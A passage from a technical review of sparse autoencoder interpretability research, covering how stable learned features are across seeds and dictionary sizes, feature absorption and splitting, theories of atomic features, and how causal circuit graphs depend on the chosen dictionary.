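As the training data increased from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable features fell at first and then levelled off at about 8%. This share also varied with depth, from 22% at layer 4 of GPT-2 to 3% at layer 10.

### Why 30% and 75% can both be right

An average reappearance rate of 0.75 means that a second run will contain, on average, a match for 75% of the first run's features. Paulo and Belrose's 30% is the same kind of quantity, so the difference between the two needs explaining.

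The Llama SAEs had eight times as many features as the others, came from a much larger model, and reconstructed the output of an MLP block instead of the residual stream, the main channel that carries information from layer to layer. Paulo and Belrose found that overlap falls as the dictionary grows and as more features are active at once, and rises with longer training. Their stricter matching rule probably explains less of the gap than these differences do. In the Pythia experiment, when the encoder and decoder matchings disagreed about a feature's partner, the average cosine was only 0.33, so most of those features would have failed a decoder-only test too. Because the SAEs differed in several ways at once, we can't tell from the two figures how much each difference contributed.

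Other studies report the average cosine similarity of the matched pairs. *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) does this for language models, and *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) does it for image models.

| Study | SAEs | What the figure measures | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | TopK, about 131,000 features, Llama 3 8B | share of features matched by both encoder and decoder | 30% |
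| Paulo and Belrose | TopK, 32,768 features, Pythia-160M | same | 42% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | TopK, 16,384 features, GPT-2 | average reappearance rate, decoder only | 75% |
| Song and colleagues | TopK, language-model activations | average cosine of matched pairs | 0.80 |
| Fel and colleagues | TopK, 2,000 features, DINOv2 (an image model) | average cosine of matched pairs | 0.54 |

The same average cosine can correspond to different shares of features passing the 0.7 threshold. If 80% of the features are identical to their partners and the rest are at right angles to theirs, the average is 0.8 and 80% pass. If every pair has a cosine of exactly 0.8, the average is the same but all of them pass. Fel and colleagues interpret their own figure, as a first approximation, as half the concepts surviving and half being new. This is right only if every pair is either identical or at right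 angles.

### Do the unstable features matter?

One reply to these results is that the features that fail to reappear have little effect on the model. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this by masking features (setting their activations to zero in the SAE's reconstruction) and running the rest of GPT-2 on the result. They masked either $N$ randomly chosen stable features or $4N$ unstable ones. They used more unstable features because these are active less often, at 0.18% of token positions on average, against 0.44% for stable features. The 4:1 ratio more than makes up for that difference.

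Masking the stable features still harmed reconstruction and next-word prediction much more than masking the unstable ones. Masking even a large number of unstable features changed the loss only modestly. The unstable features also tended to respond to spelling, such as "Tor" at the start of a word, while stable ones more often responded to phrases or grammatical roles.

This is good evidence that unstable features matter little on average over ordinary text, but a causal claim is usually about one behaviour. Suppose a feature is active at 0.18% of positions, or about once in 550 tokens. If masking it raised the loss by 1 at each of those positions, the average loss would rise by only 0.0018. One unstable feature responded to the surname "Gordon". It could hardly affect the average loss on web text, but it might be the most important feature in a study of how the model completes that name.

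The test also compared only the two extremes, leaving out the 38% of features in between. A researcher who picks a feature for its effect on some behaviour could easily pick one of those. Gerasimov and colleagues don't dismiss the less stable features. When they built an SAE from features with high reappearance rates and trained it a little further, some of its features moved towards directions that reappear less often, which suggests those directions help with reconstruction.

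### Different directions in the same subspace

A feature may fail to reappear because the second SAE missed that part of the activation space, or because it covered the same part with different directions. Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence for the second explanation.

They first asked how many dimensions the unstable features occupy. Their measure, effective rank, uses the singular values $\sigma_k$ of the matrix of decoder directions, which describe how far the directions spread along each of a set of perpendicular axes:

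$$\text{ER} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\Big), \qquad p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}.$$

The effective rank is 10 if the directions spread equally along ten axes and not at all along the others. With equal numbers of features in each group, the effective rank was 59–65% of the 768 dimensions for unstable features and 80–81% for stable ones.

They then took the main axes of the unstable features in one run and measured how much of the unstable features in a second run lay in the space those axes span. The first run's axes captured almost as much as the second run's own axes. A classifier trained to identify unstable features from their decoder directions in one run also worked about as well on another. The unstable features therefore occupied a reproducible region, even though their individual directions changed with the seed.

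However, that region is large. Its effective rank of 59–65% corresponds to 450–500 dimensions, and a random subspace of 450 dimensions would contain 59% of the squared length of an average direction. Some overlap would therefore occur by chance, so the evidence for a shared subspace is the close agreement between the two sets of axes.

Gerasimov and colleagues used a synthetic model to show how this could happen. They created 100 artificial features in a 32-dimensional space, with eighty pointing in general directions and the other twenty lying in one plane. Each artificial activation was the sum of eight features, and they trained TopK SAEs on these sums from several seeds. The eighty general features reappeared almost every time, and the SAEs' directions closely matched the originals. The twenty in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

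The twenty features are hard to separate because a plane has only two coordinates. The sum of unit vectors at 0° and 60° equals a single, longer vector at 30°, so the sum doesn't determine which features went into it. Many sets of features explain the data about equally well, and the seed influences which set the SAE learns. Rotation within the plane can't be the whole explanation, though, because twenty directions spread around a plane would nearly always have a neighbour within 46° and so would count as reappearing at a threshold of 0.7. Either some of the learned features pointed partly out of the plane, or the features left much of it uncovered.

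Gerasimov and colleagues say this mechanism can produce unstable features, but they don't claim that it produces all of them. Paulo and Belrose raise the related possibility that SAEs with different seeds settle on different linear approximations when a network represents something in a way that no set of directions captures exactly.

### What does greater stability cost?

Song and colleagues argue that researchers should prioritize consistency across runs. If features change from run to run, researchers have to relabel them each time, and nobody can replicate a circuit built from them. They add that applications such as steering already assume that features are well defined and consistent.

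One way to get more consistent features is to choose a different SAE design. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several designs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features:

| Design | Active features | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 62% |
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81% |
| ReLU with L1 | 91 | 85.6% | 0.6% | 76% |
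| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 2.8% | 72% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62% |

With about the same number of active features, ReLU with L1 was much more stable than TopK but explained less of the variance. It nearly matched the reconstruction of the sparser TopK SAE while remaining more stable, but needed almost three times as many active features. JumpReLU, which learns a separate activation threshold for each feature, lost little reconstruction quality, and its share of unstable features was between those of the other two.

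HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary at several levels of sparsity, so a short list of active features must give a good reconstruction before a longer list adds detail. Gerasimov and colleagues also describe a design that orders the whole dictionary and requires each successively larger initial portion to reconstruct the activation. This leaves two runs less freedom to arrange the same features differently.

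Paulo and Belrose also found ReLU with L1 more stable than TopK, whereas Song and colleagues found the reverse. *Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) discusses this conflict without settling it. It reports one suggestion that the studies had different numbers of dead features, which no longer activate on any input. A dead feature can stay close to where its random seed placed it, so counting dead features would make a design look less stable.

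A second approach is to pool features from several runs. Gerasimov and colleagues collected the features of independently trained SAEs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 that reappeared most often and briefly trained the resulting SAE. It explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary TopK SAE and had far fewer unstable features. It did slightly better on two standard benchmarks and slightly worse on two others. The main drawback is having to train several SAEs to get one. Pooling also makes the dictionary stable partly by leaving out features that did not recur consistently across runs, which may include the feature that a particular study needs.

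Archetypal SAEs, designed by Fel and colleagues, restrict each decoder direction to a weighted average of real activations, with non-negative weights that add up to one. In practice, the averages are over the centres of clusters of activations, and a relaxed version lets each direction move a short distance away from its average. On DINOv2, the relaxed version appeared more stable than TopK, with an average matched cosine of 0.93 against 0.54, and it explained almost exactly as much variance.

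Brzozowski and Chung give a simpler explanation for this stability, which is that every archetypal run began with the same cluster centres as its decoder directions, so the dictionaries were identical before training started. Untrained SAEs with this initialisation would be perfectly stable by the same measure. When the archetypal runs began from different random directions, their dictionaries moved closer together during training, but more slowly than those of ordinary TopK SAEs. After 50 million tokens, the remaining distance (one minus the cosine with the nearest neighbour) was about 0.35, compared with 0.17 for TopK.

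They also gave ordinary TopK SAEs the shared starting point, and these ended up closer to each other than the archetypal ones did, on both DINOv2 and Pythia-160M. They used one class of images and one layer of one language model, and didn't try other training settings, so archetypal SAEs may do better elsewhere. But the original comparison doesn't show that the restriction itself makes independent runs agree.

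A shared seed can also produce misleading agreement between SAEs other than archetypal ones. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that it had started every SAE in its public Gemma Scope collection from the same seed. Paulo and Belrose think an earlier study's success in matching features between neighbouring layers probably depended on this. A shared seed makes labels easier to reuse, but agreement between runs is evidence about the activations only if the runs could have disagreed. Even then, the network itself may not use the features that the runs reproduce.

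### Feature, cluster or subspace?

A causal claim needs its unit to have the same effect in another run, and matching decoder directions don't guarantee that. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this directly on two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li removed a feature's contribution from the activations, recorded the change $\delta$ in the model's output, and then did the same with the feature's match in another run, which gave a change $\delta'$. The pair passed if

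$$\frac{\sum\|\delta' - \delta\|^2}{\sum\|\delta\|^2} \le 0.25,$$

where the sums run over a set of images that Li had kept out of the SAEs' training. A match with exactly half the original effect would just pass.

In three combinations of model, layer and dictionary size, 12%, 41% and 70% of matched pairs passed. Among pairs that met the usual threshold, with encoder and decoder cosines both above 0.7, 59%, 79% and 89% passed. A researcher who relied on that threshold would therefore have been wrong about the effect for 11% to 41% of those pairs. No pair passed when Li shuffled the matches, so the successes were not due to chance.

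Two features can fail this test because they are active in different places or by different amounts. At the layer where the SAE sits, the difference between their contributions is

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho,$$

where $c$ is the decoder cosine, $\rho$ is the cosine between their activation values across the image patches, and $r$ is the ratio of their overall strengths. If the directions and the strengths are identical but $\rho$ is 0.8, the difference is 0.4, which is above the limit of 0.25. Li found that this calculation predicted the result of the full test for nearly every pair, so researchers can use it as a cheap first check. It isn't a substitute, because one pair repeatedly passed it and still had different effects on the output.

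A feature can therefore be the unit of a causal claim if it reappears under other seeds and if interventions on its counterparts have the same effect. Between 8% and 57% of sampled features passed Li's test in all four other runs, depending on the setting. The method should carry over to language models, but the percentages may not, because Li used image models and trained the SAEs on only 4,000 images.

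When a single match fails, a cluster of features in the other run might have the same effect. Li tested this by combining up to eight features and by fitting a weighted sum of the whole dictionary, but it rarely helped. For pairs with a cosine of 0.7 or below, the weighted sum succeeded at most 11 times in any setting, out of hundreds or thousands of pairs. However, Li was still trying to rebuild one feature from many. Removing a whole cluster in each run and comparing the effects would be a fairer test of the cluster as a unit.

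When the individual directions change with the seed but the subspace they span does not, the subspace is the natural unit. The researcher would then replace the activation's entire component in that subspace, as in an interchange intervention, without saying which directions inside it are real. Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison of feature directions suggests that such subspaces exist, but they did not intervene on them. Replacing 450 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions would also change too much to explain any particular behaviour. A useful subspace would have to be much smaller, and the researcher would have to show that intervening on the versions from different seeds has the same effect.

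*PhysSAE* (2026) illustrates a still coarser kind of claim, about how localised causal effects are. It studies networks that solve physics equations. SAE features from different seeds matched with an average cosine of only about 0.35, but the measure of localisation stayed stable when the researchers retrained the networks. This is encouraging, although stability across retrained networks is not the same as stability across SAE seeds.

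*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, recommends reporting stability across seeds and treating SAE features as one valid approximate decomposition among several. If no unit is reproducible, a researcher can still report the operation performed, because adding a given vector has the same effect whichever seed produced it.

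## Do the features settle as the dictionary grows?

Researchers also have to choose a dictionary size. A larger SAE might keep the features of a smaller one and add rarer ones, in which case dictionaries would converge on a single list as they grew. Or SAEs of each size could divide up the same activations differently. Leask and colleagues concluded from experiments on two language models that no dictionary size yields a unique and complete list of basic features. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that such a list exists and that larger SAEs recover more of it. If they are right, a researcher could defend a feature as a causal variable partly by showing that it also appears in larger dictionaries.

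### What does a larger dictionary add?

Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that no unit breaks down into smaller ones. They tested completeness with SAE stitching. They added a feature's term from a larger SAE to the reconstruction of a smaller one and measured the change in error. If the error falls, the feature carries information that the smaller SAE lacked, and they call it novel. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already had that information and the sum now counts it twice. They call this a reconstruction feature and swap it in for its counterparts in the smaller SAE instead of adding it.

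Testing every combination would take too long, so Leask and colleagues used cosine similarity as a shortcut. In GPT-2, adding a feature to the smaller SAE tended to reduce the error if the feature's cosine with every decoder direction in that SAE was below 0.7. In a dictionary of 1,536 features, 657 (43%) had no close counterpart in a dictionary of 768. Adding these features to the smaller SAE cut its error by almost 10%. One of them was active on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the smaller dictionary had cosines of only about 0.3. Leask and colleagues moved in steps from 768 features to 12,288 by adding novel features and then swapping groups of reconstruction features, and on average the error fell at each step.

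Retraining alone explains little of this, because 94% of features had a counterpart in another SAE of the same size. The result shows that small dictionaries are incomplete, but not that the features fail to settle, because a dictionary of 1,536 features that kept all 768 from the smaller one would still be half new.

### Taking features apart

The more serious challenge is to the idea that features are atomic. Some features in the larger SAEs closely resembled several features in a smaller one, which suggested that the larger SAEs had learned compounds. Leask and colleagues illustrate how this could happen using a network that represents three colours and three shapes. Six features are enough to describe any coloured shape, but each one needs two active features, such as "blue" and "square". A dictionary with room for nine can give each combination its own feature, so that "blue square"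 needs only one. Training with a sparsity penalty favours the second dictionary, although it contains no new information.

To look for compound features, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first. The training examples were the 49,152 directions in a GPT-2 dictionary, and the meta-SAE rebuilt each one from an average of four of its 2,304 meta-features. It rebuilt the direction of a feature for Albert Einstein from meta-features for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The meta-features also resembled the features of an ordinary SAE of similar size. When the researchers replaced each meta-feature's direction with its nearest neighbour from that SAE and retrained the encoder, the reconstruction got only slightly worse.

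The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the directions, so the decompositions were far from exact. Leask and colleagues also gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, the descriptions of a feature's meta-features and asked it to pick the feature from five candidates. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The 73% is probably somewhat too high, because the same model had written each meta-feature's description after seeing the features that the meta-feature helps to rebuild, including the one to be guessed.

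Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and keeping whichever suits the task. They are unsure whether canonical units exist, and they did not study very large SAEs. Their advice leaves a problem for causal analysis, because a researcher who picks the size that gives the clearest causal result has chosen the variables to fit the conclusion.

### Splitting and absorption

The best-known effect of enlarging a dictionary is feature splitting, in which one feature in a small SAE becomes several narrower ones in a larger SAE. For example, a feature for base64 (a way of writing data as text) became separate features for letters, digits and encoded text. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found one feature for words starting with a lowercase "l" and another for words starting with a capital "L". They don't consider this much of a problem,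 because a researcher can easily find both features and treat them as a pair.

Absorption is harder to notice. It happens when one concept (the child) never occurs without another (the parent), as "elephant" never occurs without "starts with E". Suppose a network represents "eagle" by $\mathbf{e}$, the direction for the first letter, and "elephant" by $\mathbf{e} + \mathbf{h}$, where $\mathbf{e}$ and $\mathbf{h}$ are perpendicular unit vectors. An SAE with separate features for $\mathbf{e}$ and $\mathbf{h}$ reconstructs "elephant" with two activations of 1, so its L1 penalty is 2. Another SAE could point its second feature along $(\mathbf{e}+\mathbf{h})/\sqrt2$ and reconstruct "elephant" equally well with that feature alone, at an activation of $\sqrt2$. Its penalty is about 1.41, so training favours this second SAE, even though its "starts with E" feature is off for "elephant".

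Suppose also that later layers name the first letter by reading how much of $\mathbf{e}$ the activation contains. Setting each feature to zero changes that amount as follows:

| SAE | Feature set to zero | "eagle" | "elephant" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate features | "starts with E" | −1 | −1 |
| Separate features | "elephant" | 0 | 0 |
| With absorption | "starts with E" | −1 | 0 |
| With absorption | "elephant" | 0 | −1 |

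The network uses the same quantity for both words. But a researcher using the second SAE would report that "starts with E" causes the model to name the letter for eagles and has no effect for elephants, where the animal feature causes it instead. Each measurement is correct, but the resulting account of the mechanism is wrong. A larger dictionary might also have room for an "eagle" feature, which could absorb the letter in the same way.

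Chanin and colleagues produced absorption in a simulation with four directions and four SAE features. When the four directions occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them. When they made one direction (the child) occur only with another (the parent), the parent's feature stopped activating wherever the child was present, and the decoder direction of the child's feature became a mixture of the two directions.

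Chanin and colleagues then found it in Gemma-2-2B. At layer 3, an SAE with about 16,000 features had one that seemed to stand for "starts with S", but on the word "short" a feature for that word activated instead. The "short" feature's direction overlapped only slightly with that of a linear classifier trained to detect words starting with S (a cosine of 0.12, about a fifth of the main feature's). But its activation was about five times as strong, so it contributed about as much in the classifier's direction as the main feature does when active. When they set features to zero one at a time while the model named the first letter of "short", this feature had by far the largest effect. The effect was no longer significant when they removed the classifier's direction from the feature before setting it to zero, so the feature affected the answer because it contained information about the first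 letter.

They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones. A researcher who uses a single feature to switch off a concept everywhere, or to monitor a model for deception, could easily miss the absorbed cases.

### Setting the wrong sparsity level

The number of features allowed to be active at once also affects what an SAE learns. In tests by Chanin and colleagues, SAEs with few active features tended to have letter features that were nearly always right when active but missed many words. Allowing more active features made the letter features catch more words, but also activate on more words they shouldn't. No SAE matched the linear classifier, and Chanin and colleagues doubt that tuning the sparsity or the dictionary size can remove absorption.

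Peng and colleagues attribute more of the problem to the sparsity setting. They imagine a network with directions for "pet", "dog" and "cat". If an SAE has only one feature for these directions, the best choice is mostly "pet" with a little of each animal mixed in, which is active for both animals. If it has two, the best choices are "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", and no feature is active for all pets. With three, each direction can have its own feature, but then representing either animal takes two active features. If the sparsity setting allows only one, the mixtures remain the best choice however large the dictionary is.

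This bears on the meta-SAE result because the average number of active features in Leask and colleagues' GPT-2 SAEs stayed roughly constant while the dictionaries grew 128-fold. If Peng and colleagues are right, too tight a limit on active features would produce compounds like the Einstein feature. They see the same problem in the SAEs that Anthropic trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, where the Golden Gate Bridge feature has neighbours for Alcatraz and other San Francisco sights. They expect such clusters to break up in a large enough SAE with a looser sparsity setting.

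### The argument for atomic features

Peng and colleagues start from a strict form of the linear representation hypothesis. They postulate that the vector a model computes for any text $x$ is exactly

$$f(x) = A\,z(x),$$

where the columns of $A$ are $M$ directions of length one and $z(x)$ lists how strongly each is present. The strengths are never negative, and at most $K$ of them are above zero for any text. They also require that no combination of up to $2K$ directions comes close to cancelling out, which ensures that $f(x)$ determines the strengths. They call the directions and their strengths atoms.

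Their uniqueness theorem compares the atoms with any alternative dictionary that also reproduces every $f(x)$ exactly and meets the same no-cancellation requirement. Under the theorem, no alternative can work with fewer than $K$ active features. An alternative with fewer than $M$ features must sometimes use at least $2K$ of them at once, and one with the same $M$ and $K$ must consist of the same atoms, possibly in a different order. The theorem doesn't cover alternatives that have more than $M$ features and use at least $K$ at a time.

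The theorem requires every set of $K$ atoms to occur together in some texts, with strengths that vary so freely that no finite number of lower-dimensional subspaces could contain all the combinations. The coloured shapes fail this richness condition because nothing is both blue and red and every strength is fixed. If "blue" and "square" varied in strength separately, their sums would fill part of a plane, and a single "blue square" direction could only cover a line. Real language also fails the condition, since no word starts with both E and S. The theorem is therefore best read as an idealised case that shows why compounds can be inefficient. Other conditions can also make a sparse dictionary unique.

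The recovery principle, their second theorem, needs less. It assumes that exactly $K$ atoms are present each time, that each atom sometimes occurs without any given other, and that strengths are spread over the whole range from 0 to 1. Let $p_i$ be the share of texts in which atom $i$ is present, and let $T(m)$ be the sum of these shares over all atoms rarer than the $m$-th most common. An SAE with $m$ features, the right sparsity $K$ and a loss within a constant factor of the best possible will recover every atom for which

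$$p_i \ge C\,T(m).$$

The constant $C$ doesn't depend on $m$ or $M$. As $m$ grows, $T(m)$ shrinks and rarer atoms pass the test, so larger dictionaries recover a longer initial stretch of the list of atoms, ordered from most to least common.

If prevalence falls with the square of an atom's rank, the number of guaranteed atoms grows only as $\sqrt m$, so making the dictionary 32 times larger increases that number less than sixfold. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that this is a weak result, and their simulated SAEs recovered far more atoms than the theorem guarantees.

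### Why doesn't absorption refute the theory?

The concept "elephant" violates the recovery principle's assumptions because it never occurs without "starts with E". Peng and colleagues prove a separate version for families of one parent and two children, where exactly one child occurs whenever the parent does. It guarantees that a large enough SAE has a feature that is active when the parent is present, and one for each child.

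This seems to contradict Chanin and colleagues' simulation, but the two make different assumptions about strength. If the letter has strength $s$ and the animal strength $t$, absorption amounts to rewriting the activation as

$$s\,\mathbf{e} + t\,\mathbf{h} = (s - ct)\,\mathbf{e} + t\,(\mathbf{h} + c\,\mathbf{e}).$$

The parent feature is off only when $s = ct$. Chanin and colleagues gave every feature a strength of 1, so $c = 1$ always works. In Peng and colleagues' theorem, the strengths vary and the child can be much stronger than the parent, so $s - ct$ would sometimes be negative, which an SAE can't represent. Their SAEs also have a fixed limit on active features, whereas an L1 penalty always favors fewer. In an early layer, the word probably determines both strengths, so a nearly constant ratio is plausible there. That may be why "short" absorbed its first letter at layer 3.

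Even where the theorem holds, it doesn't settle the causal question. The opposite rewriting is always possible:

$$s\,\mathbf{e} + t\,\mathbf{h} = (s + \lambda t)\,\mathbf{e} + t\,(\mathbf{h} - \lambda\,\mathbf{e}), \qquad \lambda \ge 0.$$

Both features are active on exactly the right words, so Peng and colleagues count them as recovered. But setting the "elephant" feature to zero now leaves $(s+\lambda t)\,\mathbf{e}$, so the amount of the letter increases by $\lambda t$. Two SAEs whose features are active on the same inputs can therefore lead to different conclusions about whether "elephant" affects the first letter.

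### Three tests of the theory

Peng and colleagues tested three predictions on Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b, two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on about 90 million texts, and raised the number of active features from 32 to 128 as the dictionaries grew.

If larger dictionaries keep the common atoms, many features of a small SAE should have matches in every larger one. With 4,096 features, 73% of the Gemini directions and 69% of the Nemotron directions had a match with a cosine of at least 0.7 in all five larger dictionaries. More common features were more likely to persist. For Gemini, they also retrained three of the SAEs from another seed:

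| Dictionary size | Matched under another seed | Matched in every larger SAE | Number matched in every larger SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 92% | 59% | 303 |
| 4,096 | 87% | 73% | 2,974 |
| 32,768 | 54% | 48% | 15,881 |

The number of persistent features keeps rising as the dictionary grows, as the theory predicts, but the share of features that persist falls among larger dictionaries. For Nemotron, only 39% persisted at 32,768 features, although they had to match features in just two larger dictionaries. In the Gemini SAE of that size, changing the seed lost nearly as many features as changing the dictionary size, so much of the instability there may have little to do with growth.

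The second prediction is that SAEs trained on different texts will share the atoms common in both. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 features on five collections of text, and each pair shared between 26% and 59% of its directions. With principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the perpendicular directions of greatest variance, the median overlap was 1% and the maximum 15%. This is good evidence that SAE features reflect more than the statistics of one collection, though principal components change easily, which makes them a weak baseline.

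To test the third prediction, that large SAEs should contain both parents and children, they looked for features matching known hierarchies: the first letters of words, the countries and continents of cities, and the classification of species. At every level of every hierarchy, the best single feature for a category was, on average, most accurate in SAEs with 65,536 or 131,072 features.

The letter "a" shows a parent disappearing and coming back. These are the shares of words that its best feature caught in the Gemini SAEs:

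| Dictionary size | Words in "ab" | Words in "ap" | Words in "as" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the middle dictionary, separate features for "ab", "ap" and "as" each included some of the direction for "a", much as "elephant" absorbed "starts with E". But the dip disappeared when Peng and colleagues gave the smaller SAEs the same 128 active features as the largest ones. They conclude that splitting may come mainly from a sparsity limit that is too tight, which makes the sparsity setting at least as important as the dictionary size.

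Another option is to build the hierarchy into the SAE. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) attaches a small SAE to each top-level feature and runs it only when that feature is active, so a child such as "corgi" can't be active without its parent. On Gemma 2-2B, this design reconstructed activations better than a standard TopK SAE. Peng and colleagues think ordinary SAEs may not need a built-in hierarchy if they are large enough and have the right sparsity.

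### What would decide between the two views?

Peng and colleagues' results are strong evidence against the view that features simply become narrower as dictionaries grow, but weaker evidence that the persistent features are atoms. The postulate requires exact linearity, while real SAEs have some reconstruction error, and vectors that summarise whole texts may behave differently from the activations inside a model that predicts the next word. The matching threshold is also lenient. In the elephant example, the absorbed direction $(\mathbf{e}+\mathbf{h})/\sqrt2$ has a cosine of 0.71 with $\mathbf{h}$, so it would count as a match for the separate "elephant" feature. Comparing when the two are active wouldn't distinguish them, since both are active on elephants.

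The two views differ about large dictionaries with enough active features per input. If there are atoms, the common features in these dictionaries should stop breaking down into interpretable parts, whereas compounds should keep appearing if SAEs only offer different ways of dividing up the activations. Finding more new features in larger SAEs won't settle the dispute, because both sides expect small dictionaries to miss some.

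A direct test would train SAEs on the same language-model activations over a grid of dictionary sizes and sparsity levels, then train a meta-SAE on each and, as a baseline, another on random directions. If the variance explained fell towards that baseline as the dictionaries grew and the sparsity limit loosened, the result would support Peng and colleagues. It would support Leask and colleagues if the variance explained stayed well above the baseline. The Gemini SAEs provide slight evidence for atoms, since the median cosine between features for "a" and its two-letter prefixes fell from 0.14 at 32,768 features to 0.01 at 131,072. But that comparison covers 22 directions, and the number of active features also doubled.

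The researchers would have to decide in advance how to choose the sparsity level. Otherwise they could blame any failure on the wrong setting, as Sofia blamed Omar's actions. Peng and colleagues mention one candidate rule from earlier work, which picks the level where the learned directions are closest to perpendicular.

Even a clear result would be about how the activations are composed, and Peng and colleagues did not intervene on either model. To find out whether a persistent feature is also a stable causal variable, a researcher could apply Li's test across dictionary sizes by removing a feature and its match and comparing how the output changes. The comparison should include inputs where the parent concept is present but its feature is inactive, because an average over all words starting with E could hide the feature's failure to activate on "elephant".

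## What happens to causal graphs built on learned features?

Researchers often join SAE features into a circuit, a small part of the network's computation that accounts for some behaviour, and draw it as a causal graph. A new dictionary replaces the graph's nodes and may also divide their effects differently. The method used to estimate the graph partly determines how much of it depends on the dictionary.

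### How is a sparse feature circuit built?

Marks and colleagues, who introduced sparse feature circuits, treat the SAE as part of the network. At each layer and token position they write the activation as

$$\mathbf{x} = \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{v}_i + \mathbf{b} + \boldsymbol{\epsilon}(\mathbf{x}),$$

where $\mathbf{v}_i$ is a decoder direction, $\mathbf{b}$ is a fixed offset and $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}(\mathbf{x})$ is the reconstruction error. Every feature becomes a node, and so does the error. A node matters if it has a large indirect effect on the output measure $m$, such as the preference for "are" over "is". Measuring each effect exactly would take a separate run of the network for every node, so they estimate the effects from gradients. The simplest estimate multiplies the change in a node by the slope of $m$ at the original input:

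$$\widehat{\text{IE}} = \nabla_{\mathbf{a}} m\big|_{\mathbf{a}_{\text{clean}}}\,(\mathbf{a}_{\text{patch}} - \mathbf{a}_{\text{clean}}).$$

An estimate based on the slope at one point can be wrong. Suppose $m = \max(0, a - 1)$ and the patch raises $a$ from 0 to 3. The true effect on $m$ is 2, but the estimate is zero because the slope at $a = 0$ is zero. Marks and colleagues therefore average the slope over ten points between the two values, a method called integrated gradients. Here the slope is 1 at seven of the ten points and zero at the rest, so the estimate is $0.7 \times 3 = 2.1$.

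An edge's weight is computed with the same kind of approximation. In outline, it is the product of the change in the earlier node, the slope of the later node with respect to the earlier one, and the slope of $m$ with respect to the later node. Marks and colleagues then average over examples and discard nodes and edges whose effects fall below chosen thresholds.

Marks and colleagues test a circuit by setting everything outside it to its average value and measuring how much of the model's performance remains. This score, called faithfulness, is 1 for the full model and 0 when every node is averaged. One of their circuits covers sentences with openings such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the main verb has to agree with "athlete". Some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural, others detect the start of the relative clause, and later ones promote singular or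 plural verbs. The researchers used a high threshold for including nodes so that people could label every one. This left 86 nodes and a faithfulness of 0.21, so the circuit is easy to follow but reproduces only about a fifth of the behaviour.

The error node holds whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct, including concepts missing from the dictionary. Although it is drawn as a single node, it is a vector with as many coordinates as the activation. The model performs badly without the residual stream's error nodes, so the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes the interpretable part of the circuit as dependent on an uninterpreted remainder. Marks and colleagues noticed that better SAEs left a smaller share of the total effect in the error nodes, and suggest using that share to measure SAE quality.

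Omitted features can also act as hidden common causes. Suppose the dictionary has no feature for some quantity $Z$, and two features in later layers, $F$ and $G$, each copy it. $F$ and $G$ will rise and fall together, although neither affects the other. A graph estimated from their activity will connect them, and a regression of the output on $F$ will attribute to $F$ the effects that $Z$ has by other routes. Setting $F$ to zero leaves $G$ unchanged, which exposes the mistake. But the intervention does not reveal $Z$, which remains somewhere in an error node.

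### Graphs drawn from co-activation

Connecting features that are active together takes much less computation. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) did this for Gemma 2 2B in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*. They took the five most active features at each token of a prompt and drew an edge between two features in adjacent layers if their activations across the prompt correlated above 0.9. They then dropped features that are active on more than 1% of ordinary text and treated each remaining connected group as a component.

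Edges based on correlations between features are weak evidence of causation. If two features are active only on the word "China", their correlation over the prompt is exactly 1, whether or not one causes the other. The order of the layers means that the later feature can't affect the earlier one, but the two could still have a common cause.

The evidence for the components is stronger, because Deng and colleagues intervened on them. On a prompt about the capital of China, the model gave "Beijing" a probability of 97%. After they set the China component to zero, its most likely answer was "Madrid", at 39%. When they suppressed one country's component and amplified another's, the model gave the second country's capital, currency or language 96% of the time. Similar swaps succeeded 75% of the time for translating words and 48% for transforming verbs.

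These tests support claims about groups of features but do not test individual edges. Even the group effects may be slightly inflated, because Deng and colleagues replaced each altered activation with the SAE's reconstruction, which also dropped the error term.

### Does a high discovery score predict an effect?

The same gap between association and intervention arises when researchers choose the nodes. They often rank features by how closely their activations track a behaviour, then steer or ablate (set to zero) the top features. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives a small example of why this can fail. A network holds the same number in two places, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and its output is $x_2$. Across inputs, the output rises by 1 whenever $x_1$ does, so regressing the output on $x_1$ gives a coefficient of 1, but changing $x_1$ alone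 has no effect on the output.

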